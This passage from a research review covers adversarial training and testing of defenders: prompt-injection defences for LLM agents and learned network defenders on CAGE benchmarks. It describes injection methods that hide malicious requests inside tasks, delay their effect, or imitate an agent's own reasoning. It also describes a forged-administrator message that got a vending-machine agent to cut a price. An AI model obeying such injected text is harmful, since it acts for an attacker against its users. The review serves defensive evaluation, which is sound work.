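They first showed that many defences detect only obvious injections. They rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, keeping the attackers' goals but making the malicious request look like part of the task and take effect several steps later. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks the agent's actions.

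CODEL's attacker, or prober, looks for these delayed attacks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many options and returns most often to the promising ones. It chooses when to inject the text, what kind of trick to use and the exact wording. It gives each option this score:

score = (successes / tries) × average delay + exploration bonus

The delay is the time between the injection and the agent's first wrong step, as a fraction of the run. An option that works 40% of the time with an average delay of 0.5 scores 0.20 before the bonus, ahead of one that works 60% of the time with a delay of 0.2, which scores 0.12. The bonus is larger for options the prober has rarely tried.

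The agent then trains on the attacks that worked, and the prober searches again. Over ten rounds, the prober's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the researchers stopped training the agent but let the prober continue, the prober's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

On AgentDojo itself, CODEL cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 36.4% to 4.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against CODEL. Three other defences let through fewer attacks on that model, but their agents completed fewer tasks.

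Yang and colleagues also tested the trained agent, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against the agent and 18.9% against MetaSecAlign, the strongest alternative. ASPI's attacks succeeded 12.4% and 17.5% of the time, respectively. These are better tests than replaying training attacks, but both sets use AgentDojo's tasks, which were familiar to the agent. The attacks may also be fairly weak, since those of Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat MetaSecAlign, although in a different test.

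OpenAI has applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Each training example works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, one of several defenders, a malicious goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result or file.
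2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out, and these earn no reward.
4. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the original task.

Early in training, the attacker mostly told defenders to ignore their instructions. Later it learned to imitate a defender's own reasoning, so that the defender mistook the attacker's text for its own earlier conclusion. Outside the simulator, GPT-Red got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50. It sent the agent a message with forged details that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. A similar message might get a network defender to unblock an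 intruder's account.

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate its reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios taken from a 2025 competition and succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6, but its training had included only earlier models.

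The exercise is not fully independent, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people had written for the competition, but those people were not trying to beat GPT-5.6. Its success rate was lower, ranging from just over 50% to 89%, when Wallace and colleagues held back whole types of task and GPT-Red's strongest attacks from training, though scoring errors may have lowered some of the figures.

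### Problems in joint training

Attacker and defender can cycle through the same strategies, as they would in the two-server game without an archive of old strategies. CODEL's falling attack rate does not rule this out, because it measures each prober only against the agent of the same round. Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender would reveal a cycle. Wallace and colleagues did this in a smaller self-play run and found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating all the saved defenders, which is strong evidence that the attackers were not cycling.

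Double oracle reduces the risk by keeping pools of old policies. Tong and colleagues' runs converged in fewer than 15 rounds, although convergence was not guaranteed because their game allows infinitely many policies.

A defender may also forget how to stop old attacks while learning to stop new ones. The usual remedy is to replay the old attacks, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo do. They keep the replay share at 20%, so each earlier round's portion shrinks as training continues. By the tenth round, nine earlier rounds split that 20%, leaving about 2.2% each if every round produced the same number of attacks. Malikussaid and Sutiyo did not test their detector without replay, so the benefit of replay is uncertain.

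CODEL limits forgetting by restricting how much the agent can change. It keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, a technique known as LoRA. It also penalises the agent for behaving too differently from the previous round. Yang and colleagues did not test either measure separately.

Training against a single opponent can make either side too specialised. In OpenAI's early experiments, attackers that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved against it but did worse against others. To address this, OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the rest, which suggests that the model had learned to adapt to each opponent.

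CODEL provides similar evidence about defenders. The table shows results on AgentDojo for the full method and three reduced versions, all using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| Full CODEL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Fixed attacks instead of a learning prober | 9.7% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
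| No reward for safety | 23.7% | 64.7% | 40.7% |
| No reward for progress on the task | 11.9% | 57.4% | 49.2% |

The agent trained on fixed attacks resisted all of them by the last round, but in the final test, more than twice as many attacks succeeded against it as against the full version.

The last row shows how training can damage ordinary performance. An agent that learns only to avoid injections may refuse or abandon legitimate work. CODEL therefore scores safety and progress separately at each step. An agent that refuses an injection and advances the user's task earns 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 points. If it refuses the injection but wastes the step, it scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Following the injection loses 8 points, which progress in the same step cannot offset. By default, a quarter of the training examples contain no attack, which helps the agent keep its ordinary skills.

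A low attack success rate can hide this kind of damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 3.4% of attacks succeeded against TSGuard, but the agent safely completed no tasks under attack. A network defender would fail in a similar way if it restored or isolated machines whenever anything looked suspicious. Designers can check for this by running each new version of the defender with no attacker present and measuring how much legitimate work it interrupts. CAGE 2's Sleep attacker, which does nothing, allows part of this check, because any points the defender loses come from unnecessary restores.

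## Testing trained defenders against adaptive attackers

A defender's score depends on the attacker it faces as well as on how well it defends. Researchers test defenders against four kinds of attacker, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Attacker in the test | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| The attacker from training | The defender has learned to counter that attacker, possibly by relying on its habits |
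| A scripted attacker it has not met | The defence does not depend on one exact script |
| An attacker that a person has tuned to do more damage | The defence survives an obvious change of tactics |
| An attacker trained against the finished defender | One training method, with a limited budget, failed to find a serious weakness |

Weak tests can rank defenders in the wrong order. In the two-server game, a defender that always watches A does better than the equilibrium policy against an attacker that always attacks A and against one that picks a server at random, but worse against one that learns to attack B.

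The order in the table also depends on a serious effort to build each attacker. A badly trained attacker can do less damage than a simple script, so a good score against it is little evidence of a strong defence.

### Unseen scripted attackers

The first CAGE challenge showed how narrowly a defender can learn. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) separately tests the winning entry's two specialists, each trained against one scripted attacker, and the controller that chose between them.

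| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist lost more than five times as many points to the unfamiliar attacker as to the familiar one. The controller did well against both, but it had trained against both, so its scores do not show how it would perform against a third. When the specialist was chosen at random, the defender lost about 42 points to B-line and 34 to Meander, so the entry's success depended on recognising which scripted attacker it faced.

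Kiely and colleagues similarly found in the second challenge that a policy trained against one attacker did badly against the others. A policy trained against all of them coped with each, but not as well as a specialist trained against that attacker alone. The organisers scored entries against the same scripts that competitors had for training, which favoured specialists.

The top three entries achieved similar scores in very different ways. The winner, CardiffUni, mostly inspected machines and removed the attacker early, while the next two relied on decoys. The scores don't show how each would cope with an attacker that could, for example, recognise decoys.

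In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested the CardiffUni defender, without retraining it, against slower versions of the attackers B-line and Meander. Each attacker had a 50% chance of doing nothing at every step. In the worst case, CardiffUni lost about 21 times as many points as against the original versions. It treated the slower Meander as B-line and chose the wrong policy.

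The new attackers made the same moves at half the speed, so they should have been easier for a good defender to handle. King and colleagues' defender, which processes the network as a graph of linked machines, lost about half as many points to the slower B-line as to the original, and no more to the slower Meander than before. Yet the competition's scoring had ranked it slightly behind CardiffUni's more fragile defender, at −57.30 against −54.57.

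This version of the graph-based defender coped with new attackers, but it relied on the order in which the simulator listed the machines. When King and colleagues shuffled the whole list, its score fell to −1,950.72, about the same as choosing actions at random. The scores of two other versions, designed to ignore the order, changed by less than 2%.

### How often researchers use fixed attackers

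In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They looked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. According to *Trident*, the review found that testing against a fixed attacker is one of the field's most common evaluation pitfalls.

Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as CAGE 4 teams. For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues examined the competition's leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with one of the two standard defenders. Three of these five sources rank defenders, and they use only the standard attacker. The other two study attacks, so they vary the attacker.

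The CAGE 4 organisers tested the best agents from the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but Rice and colleagues found that later papers cite the leaderboard scores without those results.

### Training an attacker against each defender

In August 2026, *Trident* tested five trained defenders by training attackers specifically against each one. Four of the defenders protect the CAGE 4 network, and the fifth protects a 15-machine network in the CyberWheel simulator. The defenders had trained only against scripted attackers and stayed fixed while the new attackers learned.

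Each attacker has three parts. The first summarises logs of earlier attacks. The second, the planner, is a language model with 7 billion parameters that generates a strategy from the summary. The third, another language model, turns the strategy into a program that plays a whole episode. Only the planner is trained. It generates eight strategies at a time, the simulator scores each one, and training makes strategies like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

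The planner earns rewards for progress, such as gaining root access or disrupting a service, and loses points for failed actions. It also receives a heavy penalty if its program tries to read information that an attacker would not have, such as which machines are decoys. In CAGE 4, the planner changes how likely the standard attacker is to choose each move and which machines that attacker prefers to target, but it cannot add new moves.

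For comparison, the researchers tested an untrained copy of the planner and an attacker that learned its moves one step at a time with PPO. The table shows the defender's average score, so a lower score means a more effective attack.

| Defender | Standard script | Untrained planner | PPO attacker | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (graph-based) | −202.34 | −498.74 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 |
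| H-MARL Expert (written rules choose among trained policies) | −132.63 | −598.09 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 |
| Five separately trained PPO policies | −171.09 | −435.84 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,574.59 | 2,107.84 | −66.35 | 35.70 |

All four CAGE 4 defenders did far worse against the trained planner than against the standard script. *Trident* reports an average decline of 628%, but percentages are a poor way to compare the defenders. The second version of H-MARL had the smallest decline, 138%, because it had already scored badly against the standard script, and its score against the planner was the lowest of the four.

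A poorly trained attacker can make a defender look safe. The PPO attacker had more than three times as much practice in the simulator as the planner, yet it did less damage to that version of H-MARL than the standard script did. A tester who used only PPO would have concluded that this defender copes well with learning attackers. On CyberWheel, however, PPO found a more effective attack than the planner did, so testers need more than one way of training attackers.

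The CyberWheel result needs a different interpretation from the others because that simulator rewards the defender mainly when the attacker wastes time on decoys. At first, both the planner and the defender earned points when the attacker hit a decoy, so their scores rose together. After the researchers added a penalty for hitting decoys, the planner learned to give up on machines where its attacks kept failing. The defender lost over 99% of its reward, which is good evidence that the attacker learned to avoid decoys. It is weaker evidence of damage, since the reward would also fall if the attacker avoided decoys without harming any real server.

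In CAGE 4, each planner had about 2,400 practice episodes against a copy of the defender it would later face. A real attacker would need a stolen copy of the defender and a good simulation of the network to practise this much, because thousands of attempted intrusions on a live network would draw attention. The results therefore apply to a well-informed attacker, which is the right standard for a defence that should still work when the attacker knows it.

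### A hand-tuned attacker that does no learning

Rice and colleagues published their audit of CAGE 4 in November 2026. The audit includes Wrecker, the variant of the standard attacker described earlier. They specified Wrecker by hand in the format that Trident's planner uses, without using a language model or searching for the best settings. Wrecker gains root access faster than the standard attacker, then spends much more of its time disrupting services and much less exploring. It also tends to return to machines it already controls.

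The released version of KEEP scored −187.32 against the standard script and −1,115.65 against Wrecker, while H-MARL Expert scored −136.43 and −842.76. Both defenders lost about six times as many points to Wrecker.

Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight scripted attackers from Trident's collection and several weaker versions of Wrecker. The percentages in the table show how strongly the attacker favours machines where it already has root when it picks its next target.

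| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard script | −187.32 |
| Eight other scripts | −98.52 to −205.66 |
| Wrecker's odds, with random choice of machine | −316.62 |
| Wrecker's odds, 16% weight on machines it controls | −539.17 |
| Wrecker's odds, 32% weight | −773.08 |
| Full Wrecker, 64% weight | −1,115.65 |

KEEP did better against seven of the eight other scripts than against the standard one, but a few changes to the standard attacker's settings multiplied its losses. Tests with the other scripts alone would have given a researcher good reason to call it robust to new attackers.

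In the table, the new odds alone account for about 129 of the 928 extra points KEEP lost, and adding the preference for machines already under attack accounts for the other 799. The standard attacker picks its targets at random, so a defender trained against it has rarely had to deal with an intruder that keeps going back to the same machines.

### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

A stronger attacker would do more damage to any defender, so a fall in score does not by itself measure a weakness in the defender. Measuring the weakness requires an estimate of how well a defender could have done against the same attacker.

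As a rough reference, Rice and colleagues wrote a simple defender that can see which machines the attacker really holds and restores them. Their figures imply that it lost about 275 points to Wrecker, compared with KEEP's 1,116. A defender with perfect information could therefore have avoided about 840 of the points KEEP lost. A real defender sees only alerts, so it could not avoid all of that loss, and the audit does not establish how much it could.

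Further training did not quickly solve the problem. Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP against Wrecker in three runs and tested each resulting defender three times. The average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, which still left KEEP with losses of around 1,000 or more. They also trained it against the version of Wrecker with 32% weight. One run improved KEEP by an average of 70 points, and the other two made it worse by 52 and 124. Adding a new attacker to the training is evidently not a reliable fix for KEEP, though longer training or a different method might do better.

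### How the audit affects Trident's results

Wrecker's result weakens the case that Trident's success required a language model. Against H-MARL Expert, the trained planner scored −849.85 and Wrecker scored −842.76. The scores are closely comparable because the copy of H-MARL in Trident's public code is identical to the released one. The researchers who tuned Wrecker may have benefited from Trident's published examples, one of which shows the planner learning to favour machines where it has root. Even so, someone who understood the scoring could do about as much damage to this defender without any training.

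The comparison for KEEP is less certain. KEEP lost nearly twice as many points to the planner as to Wrecker, which may mean that training found a better attack. But Trident's researchers retrained KEEP instead of using the released version, and the copy in their public code does not use the settings described in their paper. Rice and colleagues could not tell whether that copy produced the published score. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between versions of KEEP.

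The audit also found a penalty that is missing from the reward tables in the benchmark's documentation. In CAGE 4, a defender loses one point for every Restore it requests. If it requests one while still carrying out an earlier action, the simulator discards the request without an error message but still deducts the point. Both KEEP and H-MARL have code that makes them wait for the earlier action to finish, so they normally avoid losing points for discarded requests.

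Against the standard attacker, this penalty for restoring machines makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Much of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore reflects how often each defender restores machines, and isn't direct evidence that it keeps attackers out more effectively.

The Restore charge cannot explain why scores collapsed against stronger attackers. It makes up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss to Wrecker. Trident does not report how often its defenders used Restore, but each Restore takes five steps, so five defenders that wait for each one to finish can start at most 500 in a 500-step episode. KEEP's score fell by 1,881 points in Trident's test, so most of that fall must have another cause.

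Random variation is also far too small to explain the collapse. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the benchmark's evaluation script does not fix the random seed. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same policy on the same 100 networks could differ by up to 15 points against the standard attacker. That makes it hard to rank the top two leaderboard entries, which are less than five points apart. Against Wrecker, the typical error in an average over 100 episodes rises to about 32 points, but the declines in Trident and the audit are mostly many hundreds of points.

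The audit casts doubt on small differences between defenders and on the need for a learning attacker, but it strengthens Trident's main finding because a separate team used a different attacker on the released defenders and found the same kind of failure. The audit did not test Trident's other two CAGE 4 defenders or the one in CyberWheel, so it does not confirm those results.

### Defenders trained by game-theoretic methods

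The defenders in *Trident* and the audit trained against scripted attackers, so their failures are examples of the problem that game-theoretic training should solve, not evidence against it. *Trident* suggests training attackers and defenders together as future work.

The earlier studies of game-trained defenders did not include an equally strong and independent attacker. Palmer and colleagues searched for new attacks on their final CAGE 2 defence and found none that gained anything, but they used PPO for both the search and the training. Tong and colleagues trained an attacker to exploit each finished alert-ranking policy, which is a strong test, but the same team built both sides. Lanier and Vorobeychik did not measure how much a new attacker could gain against their final defence on large networks.

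Independent testing matters because a training method that misses an attack during development may miss it again in the final test. For example, if a designer had used PPO both to build and to check the second version of H-MARL, PPO could have missed the planner's much more damaging attack both times.

In the closest thing to an independent test, Yang and colleagues' co-trained language-model agent resisted two new sets of adaptive attacks better than the alternatives did. However, the agent handled everyday tasks, so the result may not carry over to defending a network. These studies do not show whether a game-trained defender would do better than KEEP against an attacker as strong as Trident's.

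### A fair test

A fair test would compare a game-trained defender with one that learned from scripts:

1. Train both defenders with the same design and the same amount of practice, so that they differ only in the attackers they trained against.
2. Fix both defenders completely, including any detectors, forecasts and random mixtures of policies, and publish the exact versions.
3. Ask a separate team to train new attackers from scratch against each defender, using at least two different methods. The team should also try hand-tuned attackers such as Wrecker.
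4. Give the attackers the same budget and the same access to both defenders.
5. Repeat the training and testing with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices.
6. Compare the most damaging attack found against each defender, and report the average as well.

The attackers should know each defender's policies and the probability that it chooses each one, but not which policy it has chosen for a given episode. This matches the assumption behind a mixed strategy. If the attackers knew less, a good result might be due to secrecy.

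#### Setting the budget

The budget should include the number of simulator steps, computing power and failed attempts. In Trident's CAGE 4 tests, each planner used about 1.2 million simulator steps and the PPO attacker used 4 million. Step counts alone are not enough to compare them, because a language model needs much more computing power per decision.

Testers should also plot the damage at several points during the attacker's training. If the damage is still rising when the training budget runs out, the final figure is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Even if it has levelled off, a different method may still find a more damaging attack.

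In CAGE 4, testers also need to check that the simulator carries out the moves their attacker chooses. An exploit takes four steps, and the simulator discards any other move the attacker tries during that time. The standard attacker waits for the exploit to finish, but a new attacker that didn't wait would lose many of its moves. This could make a defender look stronger than it is, though Rice and colleagues have not measured the effect on an attacker.

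#### Using enough seeds

Chance affects the defender's training, the attacker's training and the final test, so each needs repeating. The audit and Trident give an idea of how much the results can vary:

- **Defender training.** Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, after repairing some faults in its training program. The resulting defenders scored −190, −219 and −317 against the standard attacker.
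- **Attacker training.** Trident's researchers tried a version of their attacker that could not correct errors in its own programs. Three training runs against H-MARL Expert brought its score to −646, −741 and −1,358.
- **The final test.** With Wrecker as the attacker, an average over 100 episodes has a typical error of about 32 points. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 1,050 episodes.

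A single run can therefore be misleading. In the attacker example, a tester who ran only the first seed would have found less than half the damage that the most successful run caused. More attempts also tend to turn up a more damaging attack, so both defenders must face the same number of attempts.

McFadden and colleagues found that 44 of their 66 papers did not adequately examine how results vary between training runs. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. If each attacker trains for 1.2 million simulator steps, as in Trident, training five attackers against each of five versions of a defender would take 30 million steps. Trident's researchers used about 250 million steps to retrain KEEP once, so most teams that can train such a defender could also run the extra simulation. The language model would require additional computing.

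#### Reporting harm as well as reward

A reward combines the damage from an attack with penalties for the response, and the total can be misleading. Rice and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that overrode KEEP and ordered a Restore whenever a compromised machine was visible. Against the standard attacker, the rule scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. It made about 402 requests per episode, and the simulator penalised all of them but carried out only about 74. Without the Restore penalties, the rule scored 31 points better than KEEP.

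A fair test should therefore report separately:

- how long the attacker controls servers and user machines
- how often it disrupts an important service
- how much legitimate work fails
- how many Restores the defender requests, how many take place, and how many of those are on healthy machines.

The share of correct Restores needs a clear definition. Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct when they checked whether the attacker was really present just before each Restore finished. The figure was 71.6% when they counted a Restore as correct if the machine had raised any alert since its last repair. The second definition counts responses to false alarms as correct.

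CAGE 4's evaluation script does not record the reward at each step or which machines the attacker actually controls, so testers have to add both to the simulator's records. They should also run each defender with no attacker present, to identify any that limit damage only by constantly restoring machines.

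## From simulators to working networks

Nearly all the defenders described so far worked in simulators, where the designers choose how reliable the alerts are and what each response does. On a working network, alerts are noisier, staff need their machines, and a response can fail or break something else.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why a defender may do worse after moving from a simulator to a real network. One cause is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The other is the way designers reduce a network to observations, actions, time steps and rewards, which would remain a problem even if the simulator copied the network perfectly.

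### What changes outside a simulator

The size of a network affects how much a defender can trust an alert. Suppose a detector raises an alert each day on 99% of compromised machines and 0.1% of clean ones. In a network of 13 machines with one compromised, nearly 99% of alerts are real. In a network of 10,000 machines with one compromised, the same detector raises about ten false alerts a day, and 9% of alerts are real. A policy that learned on the small network to act on every alert would usually be wrong on the large one.

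Simulators can also supply information that no monitoring tool could, such as a flag that shows whether a machine is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call such information "magic" observations. A policy that relies on them lacks the inputs it needs outside the simulator.

Most simulators also make attacker and defender take turns, but on a real network both act whenever they are ready, and a response may take seconds or minutes. Bates and colleagues tested the effect of move order in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines. When the attacker always moved first, defenders trained with a typical reward had an average of 5.65 machines compromised. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average was 13.24, even though the defenders had trained under the same random order.

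Some responses fail, and others work but have side effects. A shutdown command may do nothing if it relies on software on the affected machine that the intruder has disabled. If a defender isolates the server that checks passwords, staff across the company may be unable to log in, even though their own machines are healthy.

### How an attacker can provoke an outage

Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. An outsider who knows the staff's user names can lock every account by entering wrong passwords, without breaking into anything. An attacker can turn an autonomous defender against its own network in a similar way, as with the noisy scans in CAGE 4.

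Suppose a defender isolates any machine that raises an alert and reconnects it after an hour. An intruder who can trigger alerts on ten machines a minute could keep 600 offline. The intruder might not need to control those machines, because forged traffic could appear to come from them.

If the defender could isolate only 20 machines at once, the outage would stop at 20. But the intruder could use up that limit in two minutes and then attack another machine, which the defender could no longer isolate. The defender therefore needs to reserve some of this allowance for important servers and call a person when the rest runs out.

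Designers could also forbid the defender from isolating certain servers. This prevents the worst outages, but an attacker who learns which servers are exempt has good reason to hide there. Narrower responses avoid some of this problem. Blocking one suspicious connection interrupts much less work than isolating the whole server, so an attacker gains less by provoking the response.

### What simulator bugs teach a defender

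A learning program adapts to the simulator as it is, including its mistakes. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found several bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator that probably influenced the strategies defenders learned:

- The simulator identified one type of decoy as another, and a defender could not remove a third type from a machine.
- Some exploits failed on machines where they should have worked.
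- Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- On some machines, the defender's observations often missed successful attacks.

The unreliable penalty shows how a bug can change a policy. In CAGE 2, restoring a server should be worthwhile if the intruder would otherwise hold it for more than one step. If the simulator applied the penalty for a compromised server only half the time, restoring would be worthwhile only if the intruder would stay for more than two steps, so the defender would learn to tolerate intrusions that the designers wanted it to stop.

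Emerson and colleagues released a corrected simulator and a much faster rewrite, MiniCAGE. MiniCAGE's scores closely matched the original's for six pairings of simple defenders and scripted attackers. This is good evidence that the two generally behave alike, but a defender trained for millions of steps might exploit a difference that simple strategies don't reveal.

### What the reward teaches

Designers can also mislead a defender with a reward that works as intended. Bates and colleagues compared a typical detailed reward, which combines penalties for compromised machines and for the defender's actions, with three much simpler ones. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward, network size and order of moves. The table shows the average number of compromised machines in Yawning Titan, including any that the attacker took and lost within one time step.

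| Reward at each step | Machines compromised |
|---|---|
| Detailed penalties | 6.21 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

The last reward did badly because once a defender improves even a little, it rarely loses every machine and so gets almost no signal to learn from.

The advantage of simple rewards was smaller in MiniCAGE. Defenders that earned a point whenever the attacker was confined to its starting area averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 under the standard CAGE 2 reward. The two rewards also produced different kinds of failure.

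| Result in MiniCAGE | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Times per episode the attacker gained root in the enterprise subnet | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Times per episode the attacker gained root in the operational subnet | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Times per episode the attacker disrupted the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Machines compromised in the worst 5% of results | 2.02 | 3.11 |

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default, and the first two rows support that recommendation. However, the operational server was disrupted about nine times as often with the simple reward, and the worst results were worse. A factory that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

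Simple rewards also work well partly because each training episode starts with a clean or almost clean network, so the defender begins close to its goal. A defender installed after an intruder has spread would not have that advantage.

### The UK's defence programme

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), tried to move trained defenders from simulators onto military equipment. The programme included the research on exploitability that Miles presented, and it ended in March 2025. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the research on defenders, and its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* described dozens of projects shortly before the programme ended. The table groups the main tests by how realistic they were.

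| Setting | Test | Reported result | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Ship's control system, with 75% of alerts observed | Winning strategies over 95% of the time | Two preset strategies |
| Simulation | Defenders moved from 9 nodes to 50 | 88.4% win rate | Not specified |
| Simulation | Defenders on 20 unfamiliar networks | Able to defend them, no score | Learned alongside the defenders |
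| Emulation | Defenders moved from the PrimAITE simulator to running software | Transfer succeeded, no score | Not specified |
| Physical | VIRA on a testbed with a robot and computers | Suitable responses to each stage | One real attack sequence |
| Physical | VIRA on a drone | Able to carry out responses, no score | Not specified |
| Physical | Defenders on a copy of a warship's control system | Deployment succeeded, no score | Not specified |

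#### Simulation

Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) began the ship study by building a simulator of the system that controls a ship's machinery, described in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*. Several defenders worked together to contain infections, remove them and restore equipment. The attacker either spread at random or used knowledge of the system to reach a target. The defenders could learn successful policies even when only half of their actions worked.

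The 95% figure is encouraging for ordinary faults, but it doesn't show that the defenders could cope with tampering. If an intrusion produces three alerts and the defender independently misses each with a 25% probability, it will miss all three only about 1.6% of the time. An attacker who can choose which alerts to hide could suppress all three every time.

In the transfer test, defenders in different parts of a network shared their beliefs about what was happening. After moving from one nine-node network to another, they won 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for defenders trained on the second network. Frazer-Nash calls the 88.4% result on 50 nodes indicative. That result dates from January 2024, and when the newsletter appeared, a follow-up project was still testing the method's limits and how well it withstands lost connections. A 50-node network is also small compared with a large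 organisation's.

The clearest example of adaptive attackers in the programme's transfer work is the test of defenders on 20 unfamiliar networks. The defenders and attackers had learned together on 60 other networks. This prepares defenders better than training against a scripted attacker, but the test did not use a separately developed attacker.

BAE Systems also extended GIGO-ToM, the model that predicts an attacker's target, to networks of up to 250 nodes and made its predictions significantly more accurate. The company wanted to find out whether the predictions could help a defender perform better, but the newsletter reports only the gain in accuracy.

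#### Emulation and physical tests

Emulation runs real software on virtual machines, so a defender has to issue commands that the software accepts. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from the programme that reports some success in moving defenders from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, the programme's most realistic test network. The move required a lot of engineering.

The Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA) is meant to give "first aid" to equipment in the field until an expert can help. On the testbed, an intruder set up remote control of a machine, scanned the network and then tried to guess passwords. VIRA blocked the specific connections used for the remote control and password guessing, and used a broader block against the scan. The researchers judged its choices comparable to a human defender's. It acted at machine speed against a real attack, but one short sequence is little evidence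 of how it would handle an attacker who had studied its behaviour.

The warship system was a Dstl copy built for research. Frazer-Nash planned further drone tests for January 2025. It also planned the programme's first exercise with human attackers, a five-day trial against a defender on an emulated network.

Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (May 2025) announced a world-first demonstration on a representative military control system. It supports the claim that trained defenders can run on such equipment, but it gives no scores and does not describe the attacker, so it does not show that they can protect the equipment from an adaptive attacker.

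### A test with simulated users and human defenders

In a Swedish test reported in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then moved them to an emulated network of 37 virtual machines. They found that earlier tests of learned defenders on emulated networks had all used fewer than ten machines. Their own defenders could handle networks of different sizes without retraining.

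Simulated staff worked on the network while Lore, an automated attack tool, tried to spread through it for two hours. Lore needed roughly that long to reach its goals if nobody intervened. The defender received alerts from Wazuh, a security monitoring tool, and could either switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

One learned defender consistently had lower total costs than a hand-written rule and stopped Lore from completing its attack. The rule also blocked Lore, but it acted on every alert and so disrupted much more legitimate work. Five people experienced in reading logs had the lowest costs, mainly because they handled false alarms better.

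The result supports learned defenders over indiscriminate rules, although well-tuned rules might have done better than those tested. Lore combines machine learning with hand-written methods, so it is less predictable than a simple script. But it was trying to spread through the network, so the test does not cover attackers who want to provoke an outage.

### What organisations use now

Commercial response systems traditionally rely on playbooks, which Frazer-Nash argues are hard to scale and take too little account of an organisation's goals. The firm has an interest in promoting an alternative, but Nyberg and colleagues' test of a rule resembling a crude playbook independently supports part of its criticism. Their experiment did not test playbooks that companies had tuned for their own networks.

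Language models offer another approach because they can respond to a new network without special training. In ARCD, a defender based on GPT-4 won 90% of simulated attacks on the ship system and 100% in PrimAITE. It could also explain its decisions and draw on earlier incidents. However, its success in altered environments depended on whether its existing knowledge was relevant. A follow-up project aimed to make it faster. An attacker may also be able to mislead such a defender through prompt injection.

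Human approval can limit the damage from a wrong decision. VIRA can act or recommend an action to an operator. Its developers also planned to add "rules of engagement" that restrict its choices, as a briefing paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had recommended. Another ARCD project built a console that lets people supervise defenders with different degrees of autonomy.

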